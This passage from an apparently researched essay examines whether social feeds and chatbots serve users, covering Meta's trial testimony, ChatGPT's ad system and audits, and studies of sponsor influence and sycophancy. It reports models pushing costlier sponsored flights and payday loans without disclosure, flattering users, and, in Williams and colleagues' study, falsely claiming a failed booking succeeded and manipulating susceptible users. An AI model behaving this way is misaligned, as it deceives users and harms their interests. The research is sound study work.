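Another trial, in Oakland that August, dealt with Take a Break, an Instagram feature that reminds people to stop scrolling but that users had to switch on themselves. A former Meta data scientist told the jury that the company had rejected a proposal to make the reminder the default because of the company's core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the feature had helped less than the company hoped (Stanciuc,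 2026, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*). Few teenagers used the feature, though the two reports give different figures, 0.2% and 1.8%. Another witness said that some of Meta's safety tools were "designed to fail" (Digital Journal, 2026, *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'*).

These are statements by witnesses in a lawsuit, and one rejected proposal doesn't show how Meta usually decides. If the data scientist's account is right, though, Meta had an easy way to help users stop and declined to switch it on because that would hurt its figures.

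Low use of an optional setting is poor evidence that few people want it, though Meta could cite it to argue that hardly any teenagers wanted the reminder. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 internal Meta document, from an earlier court case, about an Instagram option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of users turned the option on themselves, but 35% kept it when it was on by default. The share who kept it was nearly fifty times the share who turned it on. This doesn't show that everyone wanted likes hidden, since about two-thirds of people switched the default off.

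Many of the adults in Allcott and colleagues' study used time limits after a survey walked them through the setup. Teenagers may care less about such tools. Still, people respond so differently to a hard-to-find setting and a guided one that a company can make demand for self-control look large or negligible by choosing where to put the setting.

### Which preferences get through

A feed most reliably reflects a user's preference when satisfying it makes her open the app more often. Preferences about subject matter and whom to follow easily meet that condition. A dislike of clickbait does too, if the company tracks how often she opens the app for long enough.

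Recommenders are more likely to overlook unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses recommenders that fill gaps in their data about one user with data about others. The software looks for a small number of broad patterns in everyone's behaviour. Suppose that eight readers each like the same five thrillers and two readers each like the same five books on Japanese carpentry. Forty of the fifty preferences are for thrillers, so if the software can keep only one pattern, it keeps that one and recommends thrillers to the carpentry readers too. They may click on some for want of anything better, and so appear to confirm the choice. Some people try to correct such problems through what they click. In a survey of 100 users, 32 said they had clicked on something, or avoided clicking, to change what *other* people saw. Their clicks show what they value,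 but an algorithm that treats those clicks as personal taste will misinterpret them.

Feeds show people more political hostility than they want for a different reason. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the software counts the replies as interest. A company could fix much of this by giving less weight to replies and more to reposts and surveys. Experiments so far suggest that it would lose little engagement, so competition might eventually correct the problem.

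Competition is much less likely to help people who want to spend less time on the app. Better posts can satisfy users and keep them scrolling, but the company earns less when people scroll less. Helping them cut back could still be profitable if the heaviest users would otherwise delete the app, as some do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Meta could test this by turning on the break reminder for a random group of users and counting how many still had Instagram two years later.

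## Whether advertisers change what search engines and chatbots tell users

Advertisers pay social networks for people's attention, but many would pay more for a recommendation from a source the customer trusts. A chatbot can provide such a recommendation, unlike a feed of friends' photographs.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to do about his sore back, and a mattress company wants his business. The company could pay for a labelled ad below the answer. It could pay to influence which topics and products the chatbot mentions, so that mattresses come up or its brand appears in a list of five. Or it could pay to influence what the chatbot says about its mattress, so that the chatbot praises it and leaves out that it sags after two years. The man can ignore the ad, but he has no reason to discount the praise unless he knows the company paid for it.

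### Google and Amazon

Google has sold labelled ads around its search results since 2000, and Amazon sells them throughout its shop. In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, partly over these ads. Their complaint alleges that Amazon crowded its search results with irrelevant ads, which staff called "defects", and that Jeff Bezos told executives to accept more of them because the ads earned more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. Amazon denies breaking the law. If the allegation is right, Amazon sold enough labelled ads to change which products shoppers saw first, without needing to alter its ranking of unpaid results.

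Google changed its search rankings for its own benefit, not for an outside advertiser's. The European Commission found in 2017 that Google had displayed its own shopping service prominently and demoted competing price-comparison sites. On average, even the best-placed competitor appeared on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

Advertisers don't always get a good deal either. In 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google could raise the price of text ads by adjusting its auction, with little fear of losing advertisers to a competitor.

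All three cases concern positions on a page or their price. A search engine has little wording of its own to sell because it mostly lists what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes every sentence of its answers. This difference has led to warnings about ads in chatbots. One of them, *Advertising Will Change AI*, published by the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, calls the advertiser the customer "with the real money". That isn't yet true of OpenAI as a whole, since ads still bring in little of its revenue, but on the free plan the advertiser is the only customer paying for the conversation.

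### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it planned to test ads in ChatGPT (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The test began on 9 February for logged-in American adults on the Free plan or on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, 2026, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). People on the more expensive plans don't see ads, and neither do users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18.

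The ads appear below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains how the company picks them. An advertiser writes the ad and can add "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant but don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular chat. OpenAI's system compares the ad, the hints and the advertiser's web page with what the user is trying to do. If the user has left personalisation on, the system may also draw on earlier chats.

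*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets the user's intent over several messages, runs the ad auction and serves the ad. A search engine usually has only a few typed words to go on, but a chatbot conversation may show that a user with a sore back is 58, sleeps badly and has already rejected physiotherapy.

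The help page calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", but OpenAI doesn't publish the formula. In the usual version of such an auction,

score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose one meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and another bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The first scores 2.4 and the second 2.0, so the first wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 a click. Relevance gives an advertiser a discount, but the less relevant company could still win by bidding more than $6, unless OpenAI also sets a minimum relevance above 0.4.

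OpenAI selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can choose to optimize for clicks or purchases. An ad can score well on those outcomes and still be bad for the person who sees it. For example, people who are short of money may be very likely to click on an ad for an expensive loan.

### OpenAI's promise and its changing rules

OpenAI promises that ads will not influence its answers, which it calls "answer independence", and says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It says it sells only labelled ad space, separate from the answer. It also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers.

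The company has kept its promise about answers in the same words since February, but it has changed a good deal around it.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | Ads start in the United States, with none near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| March | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| August | Ads have launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and OpenAI allows some health and finance ads |
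| October | OpenAI tests ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request |

Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported the change on health and finance and counted four changes to the rules between March and mid-August. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported the October test. OpenAI began with a small group of advertisers and has since introduced a self-serve tool for buying ads, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first, and it didn't mention bids.

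OpenAI didn't break its word by making these changes. It said in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, and its list of things that "will always remain true" included the independence of answers but not the excluded topics. Still, it loosened the limits on topics and formats within eight months, while ads were earning well below its target. Someone deciding how far to trust the promise of independent answers could reasonably take that into account.

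### Outside audits of ChatGPT's ads

The best public evidence on whether OpenAI keeps the promise comes from people who ask ChatGPT questions and record what appears. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, found that in 96.37% of ad placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source.

This is roughly what we would expect if ads were really kept separate from answers. A company such as Booking.com might well appear in the other 3.63% without having paid for it, because travel answers would often cite it anyway. But SE Ranking counted only the listed sources, so its figure would not show whether an answer mentioned a sponsor without citing it or left out a fault in the sponsor's product, and either could happen.

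About one ad in seven had no connection to the topic of the prompt, and in categories such as news and politics more than half didn't. This is bad for advertisers and users, but it suggests that OpenAI isn't writing answers to fit the ads. Ads appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. "Healthcare" can cover anything from choosing an insurer to asking about a lump, so this doesn't show that ads appear beside the conversations OpenAI means to protect.

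Hungryroot, a grocery and meal-kit company, had 79.92% of ChatGPT's food and drink ads, Booking.com had 62.57% of the travel ads, and the broker Robinhood had 52.24% of the finance ads. In each category, most of the ads users see come from one company, rather than from the many competing persuaders that Hanson hoped would protect people.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report in *Ads for Agents* that an audit by Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación found that ChatGPT shows ads below its response and separate from the generated text. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of no other academic audit of ads in a working chatbot. The finding confirms that OpenAI keeps its promise about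 where ads go, but an audit of placement can't show whether the text above the ad would read differently without advertisers.

### What competitors do

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the policies that companies had published by May 2026.

| Assistant | Policy on paid placement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, introduced by an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation |
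| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in the chat, but conversations may shape the ads people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products in the app, but companies can't pay to appear among the related products |
| Claude | No ads beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placements |

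Google puts ads in the summaries above its search results, but in January 2026 it had no current plans to put them in the Gemini app. Microsoft's "ad voice" goes further than ChatGPT's label because it includes an explanation of why the ad fits the conversation. Meta can earn money from a chat without showing ads in it. The man with the sore back could talk to Meta AI about his back in the morning and see a mattress ad on Instagram that evening.

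Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, since most of its income comes from businesses. Its refusal still matters to the inheritance argument because it gives people who dislike ads an alternative. If enough of them leave ChatGPT, the market will have passed their preference on to AI companies. OpenAI reported in March, without giving figures, that few people dismissed its ads. People may be content with labelled ads below an answer, in which case the market would be giving them roughly what they want, a free assistant with some ads.

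Qiu and Mei found no working product whose maker openly auctions space inside the generated text. Academics have designed several such auctions, including some in which advertisers bid to influence individual words, so companies seem to be holding back for reasons other than technical difficulty.

### Models that receive a sponsor's instruction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks a model to favour its sponsors. They had 23 language models act as a travel site's assistant. The system prompt said that the site earned commission from certain airlines and encouraged the model to prioritise their flights, without requiring it to. A user then asked for help with a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's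 bias towards particular airlines wouldn't distort the result, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The table gives averages for five of the newer models.

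| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when suggesting a sponsored flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did the most to protect users' money but the least to tell them about the sponsor. Training a model to be helpful in one respect evidently doesn't make it helpful in others. No model gave false information about prices, flight times or stopovers, but some left out the price and some described the sponsored flight more warmly. Checking the answers only for false statements would have missed both.

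Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth to see what the models were responding to. They fitted a formula in which

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price)/wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's starting tendency, β its sensitivity to the user's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. The $750 difference is nearly twice the wealth of a user with $400 and less than 0.4% of the wealth of a user with $200,000. The company earns $13.50 from the sponsored flight at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%.

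Most models adjusted to the user's loss but responded much less consistently to the company's gain. They seem to have followed an instruction to favour a sponsor rather than worked out how to maximise the site's income. They also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This might be considerate, since a rich traveller can more easily spare $750, but it might also encourage people to present themselves as poor when they shop.

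Changing the models' instructions usually changed their behaviour, though not always in the intended direction. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many still recommended the sponsored flight some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in over 90% of trials, more than without that instruction. A deployer that wants to put its users first would therefore have to test whether its instructions work.

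Wu and colleagues wrote the instruction themselves, so these results don't show that any company gives one. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT never receives one. But a travel site that builds its assistant on somebody else's model could easily add the same few sentences, and its customers wouldn't see them. A company could also train the model to favour sponsors, which might work better, though Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

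### A request for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The main result held up. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Two Qwen models released in 2026 recommended it in 81% and 73% of trials.

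Maier and colleagues then added about thirty tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. If the prices differed by $750, a traveller who always followed the advice would overpay by about $350 on average without the table and by $7.50 with it. The table may work because the model has to write the two prices next to each other before it recommends anything.

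This helps only people who suspect a problem and think to ask, and most people don't read an answer about flights as if it came from a salesman. The remedy also depends on the cheap option reaching the model. In the experiment, the model always had exactly two flights to choose from. If a real site sent its assistant only sponsored flights, even a neutral table would leave out the unsponsored ones.

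Both teams also tested a more harmful case, in which a user in financial distress asks for advice and the system prompt promotes payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans. In Maier and colleagues' tests, the downloadable models promoted such a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The team counted answers by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so the totals included some answers that warned against payday lending, but a manual check suggested that these added less than 2%.

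Maier and colleagues conclude that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem. That leaves safety training by the developer, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest can work. The researchers instructed models in the system prompt to promote the lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%. So the developer can limit what a paying deployer can make a model do, at least when the harm is obvious.

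Experiments like these are easy to get wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the sponsored flight seemed to win only 4.7% of the time, because the language model judging the answers ran out of space and returned blanks. A company that made the same mistake when testing its own assistant could sincerely report that it had found almost no problem.

### Whether people notice

Advertisers gain most from influencing an answer when readers don't recognise the influence. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. According to Pouryousef and colleagues' summary, participants often failed to recognise the ads, even when the answer carried a disclosure. Some rated a version with ads as more credible, probably because the ads were subtle. Most viewed the ads negatively only after the questionnaire asked about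 the products.

People who did notice the ads found them intrusive, and several told the chatbot to stop. The GPT-4o version responded to their frustration by prioritising help over the ads, but the version built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled to do this.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, separated the effect of a label from the effect of an ad's position. They matched each of 258 conversations with an ad and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with or without a "Sponsored" label. Annotators compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments. They tended to prefer placements that made the ad less visible. When the ad had a label, their preference shifted towards putting it at the end.

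Labelled ads below the answer, as in ChatGPT, are close to what people choose when they know what they are looking at. But a company that learned only from user ratings, as chatbot developers often do, might well find that hidden ads score better than labelled ones, and each round of testing would then move it further towards hiding them. In this case the law protects users better than their ratings do. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear disclosure of ads, and EU law requires platforms to identify each ad and say who is behind it.

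It is less clear how much the influence harms people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and others with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose e-books that the researchers had picked at random to sponsor. The chatbot got people to choose those books much more often than ordinary placement in search results did. When the researchers then let participants choose between keeping the book and taking $1, they found no significant difference between the groups, so there was no clear sign that people valued their book less after the chatbot had influenced their choice. That fits Hayek's view that a want can come from somebody else and still be worth satisfying. It would be rash to assume the same of a mortgage or a course of treatment, where a bad choice does far more harm.

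### Ads that arrive through other companies' tools

Advertisers may be able to get ads into a chatbot's answers without the chatbot company's cooperation. AI agents increasingly use other companies' tools to search or shop, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The model uses the text a tool returns to write its answer, so an ad in that text can reach the user even if the chatbot company didn't sell it.

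In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). The ads were hard to recognise. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. About two-thirds of the links hid where they led.

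A model can leave out an ad's label when it writes its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard tag that the user's app would display whatever the model wrote. They also cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". The effect was weaker when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform.

### How to detect influence on live answers

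Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial arrangement) − P(product recommended, without it)

Outsiders can't see what a chatbot would have answered without ads, so they have to find or create a comparison. ChatGPT makes this possible because users on the Free plan can turn ads off in return for fewer messages. Auditors could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask all of them the same shopping questions. If advertisers' products came up in 10% of answers without ads and 12% with them, about 3,800 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing free accounts with expensive ones would be less reliable, because the plans may use different models.

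An advertiser could run a more reliable test by switching its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks and counting how often ChatGPT recommended the company each week. Comparing the months before and after a campaign would mislead, because a company often gets more press coverage and publishes new web pages when it starts advertising, and a chatbot may pick up both.

Neither test would catch a change that affected everyone. If a developer trained its model to speak well of products in general, or to turn conversations towards shopping, accounts with and without ads would get the same answers. Only internal records could reveal this, such as the system prompts, the instructions given to people who rate answers, and the figures managers look at before a launch.

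Those launch figures deserve the most scrutiny because they could let advertising shape answers without any advertiser asking for it. For example, OpenAI might test two versions of ChatGPT, one that answers questions about a sore back by explaining some stretches and another that also discusses mattresses. If the second version brought in more ad clicks and managers counted ad income when choosing, they would launch it. Millions of people with sore backs would then start hearing about mattresses, even though OpenAI could truthfully say that no advertiser had influenced any particular answer.

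## Whose approval chatbots are trained to win

Training makes a chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The inheritance argument holds only if those scores reflect what customers want. Developers have taken scores from sources that often disagree: paid raters, their own staff, users pressing a thumbs-up button, strangers voting on a website, and software that checks whether an answer is right.

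### Forty contractors and a chat room

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), published before ChatGPT's release, is one of the fullest public accounts of who supplies the ratings. It describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which often just continued a text, into InstructGPT, which did what people asked. One section discusses whom OpenAI was aligning the model to.

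OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of them spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote example answers and compared answers the model produced. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison divided them to the same degree, the split would be about 84 to 16, and about one in six of the labels used to train the reward model would have gone against the majority view.

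Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They therefore say they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's, as well as to the contractors'.

For example, the researchers told contractors to reward answers that showed humility about what the model knew. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction helped to cause this kind of hedging, which a customer would be unlikely to ask for.

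Customers had a different kind of influence, because the questions the model practised on came from people and businesses using OpenAI's programming interface. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which its users might not want. The contractors couldn't tell when such a conflict existed, because they didn't see where an answer would appear. The customers also weren't typical, since OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

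The developer therefore decided what counted as a good answer, and the people who would read the answers had little say, though they still gained a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, using about 2% of the computing power that GPT-3's original training took. Hired contractors also judged the helpfulness, but few people who tried both models would have preferred GPT-3.

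Developers now use more signals than OpenAI did in 2022, and outsiders often can't see how developers combine them. Lambert and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, although they tested the finished chatbots heavily.

### What a rater is for

A company that disagrees with its raters has to decide whether to overrule them. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the answer depends on why the raters' judgments count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

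| Role of the raters | Whom the company should choose | When it may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence | People who know the subject, or a cross-section of the community | When it has better evidence |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Not merely because it disagrees |

If raters are an *extension* of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the model learns the developer's values however many raters the developer hires. If raters provide *evidence*, they know something the designers don't, such as whether a medical answer is correct or what a community finds offensive. If raters have *authority*, their decision counts because of who they are, much as a jury's does. Coyne thinks raters could have authority only if they represented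 the public and the company had agreed to let them decide.

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension, because OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early RLHF work was closer to evidence, because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. But its researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, so the designers' views could still influence the workers' judgments.

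Authority over whose ratings count appears mostly in research proposals. One proposal, jury learning, uses software to model each rater separately and requires whoever uses the system to decide openly which groups' raters count and in what proportions.

Coyne warns companies against presenting their raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public while selecting, instructing and overruling them to suit the company. A company that did this would seem to share the blame for decisions that were really its own, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

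None of these roles gives customers any special standing. A thumbs-up is evidence of what a user liked at that moment. She isn't applying company policy when she presses it, and the people who bother to press it are unlikely to be a fair sample of the public. A defender of the inheritance argument could answer that customers don't need anyone to appoint them because they can take their business elsewhere, but training on thumbs-ups doesn't measure whether they do.

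### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested how far users' ratings could be trusted when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. People soon noticed that the new version praised almost anything. The writer Jasmine Sun recounts on jasmi.news that some made a game of asking it about absurd business ideas or whether it was fine to have stopped their medication.

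OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

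An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.08:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

If both new signals get 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.04:

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

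A team that tested each signal separately would approve both.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

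The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

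In Coyne's terms, OpenAI had treated users' ratings as decisive and then decided that they were only evidence. It wrote that it had a responsibility "to interpret that feedback correctly". Sun describes the episode as a conflict between OpenAI's product goals and its safety goals, and between what users say they want from AI and what they reward with a click.

The episode is some evidence against the view that AI serves whoever deploys it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. But it also wanted users to be pleased, and training for that produced sycophancy anyway.

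OpenAI reversed the update within days of users complaining in public, even though the model had done well in the company's own trials. Defenders of the market can cite this as evidence in their favor, but the flattery was so blatant that people were posting screenshots of it. People would have less to post about a model that took their side only a little too often. The protests when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o also showed that some users wanted to keep the warmth.

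### Why agreement scores well

People may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, even when it leaves them worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had voted that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one example that The Decoder retells, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"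 and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more strongly than the others that they had been right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

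Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

In another of the experiments, participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People thought less of replies they believed came from an AI, but flattery in those replies changed their judgment just as much. Many participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

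A company that trained on these participants' ratings would teach its model to take people's side. But the experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked people after a single conversation whether they would come back, rather than tracking whether they did. People who enjoy being agreed with at first may tire of it within days, as many ChatGPT users seem to have done.

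Cheng and colleagues also mention cases linking sycophantic chatbots to self-harm and suicide, including one that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. Plaintiffs have alleged that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged and emotionally dependent, and OpenAI denies responsibility. By its own account, OpenAI looks at usage patterns, among other figures, when it tests a new model on users, but that is far from showing that it set out to make anyone dependent.

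### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced. The most recent broad measurement, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. The researchers used another AI model to count the considerations each model offered for and against what the user was inclined to do. All 102 offered more considerations for than against, and each one, on average, agreed with users and flattered them.

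The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and no significant trend in its other measures. Newer models should be worse if competition is pushing companies to flatter users more and more, and should probably be better if it is pushing them towards what users want on reflection. The two pressures may roughly cancel out, or sycophancy may have little effect on which chatbot people choose.

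A lean towards support isn't always a fault, since many people ask about sensible plans. But all 17 companies' models lean this way, and competition does little to correct a bias that every company shares. The differences between models may still be large enough to matter. About three-quarters of the 102 models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two OpenAI models the researchers used in their main experiment.

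Newer models do much better on simpler tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models on three kinds of question, including questions with a false premise and questions where the user pushed back against the model's answer. The models showed no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. But one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, went along with the user's framing in five of ten personal conflicts where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong.

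Ten conflicts is a tiny sample, but the contrast makes sense. A developer can easily check whether a model abandons a correct sum when a user objects, but has no agreed answers for checking what it says about a quarrel with a friend. Customers who rely on the sum will also want the model to stick to it.

### Models that find the susceptible users

All these tests measure a model's average behavior, so they could miss a model that behaves badly only with certain people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' ratings can produce such a model.

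The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. It chatted with users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the failure. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

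Most real people would presumably object to that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. These users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful plans. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encourage those plans, while giving almost everyone else sensible advice. In a further test, it still learned to do this without any mention of gullibility in their backgrounds.

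A company could easily mistake a chatbot's manipulation of a few users for progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of conversations get a thumbs-up, and manipulation raises this to 95% in the 2% of conversations with susceptible users. The overall rate rises to 60.7%, so the new version wins the test. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find, on average, two manipulative ones.

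Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to catch. The manipulative models often scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy.

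The study's users weren't real, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The results apply to real use only if some people reward harmful encouragement, which seems likely enough, but nobody knows how many do. A company that read its users' conversations closely might also catch what the standard tests missed.

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings learns which customers it can exploit, though those ratings also seem the most direct way for customers to put their values into it. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and so can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses.

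### Votes from strangers

Developers also compete for the approval of people who may never use their products. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, and journalists and the AI industry follow the ranking closely.

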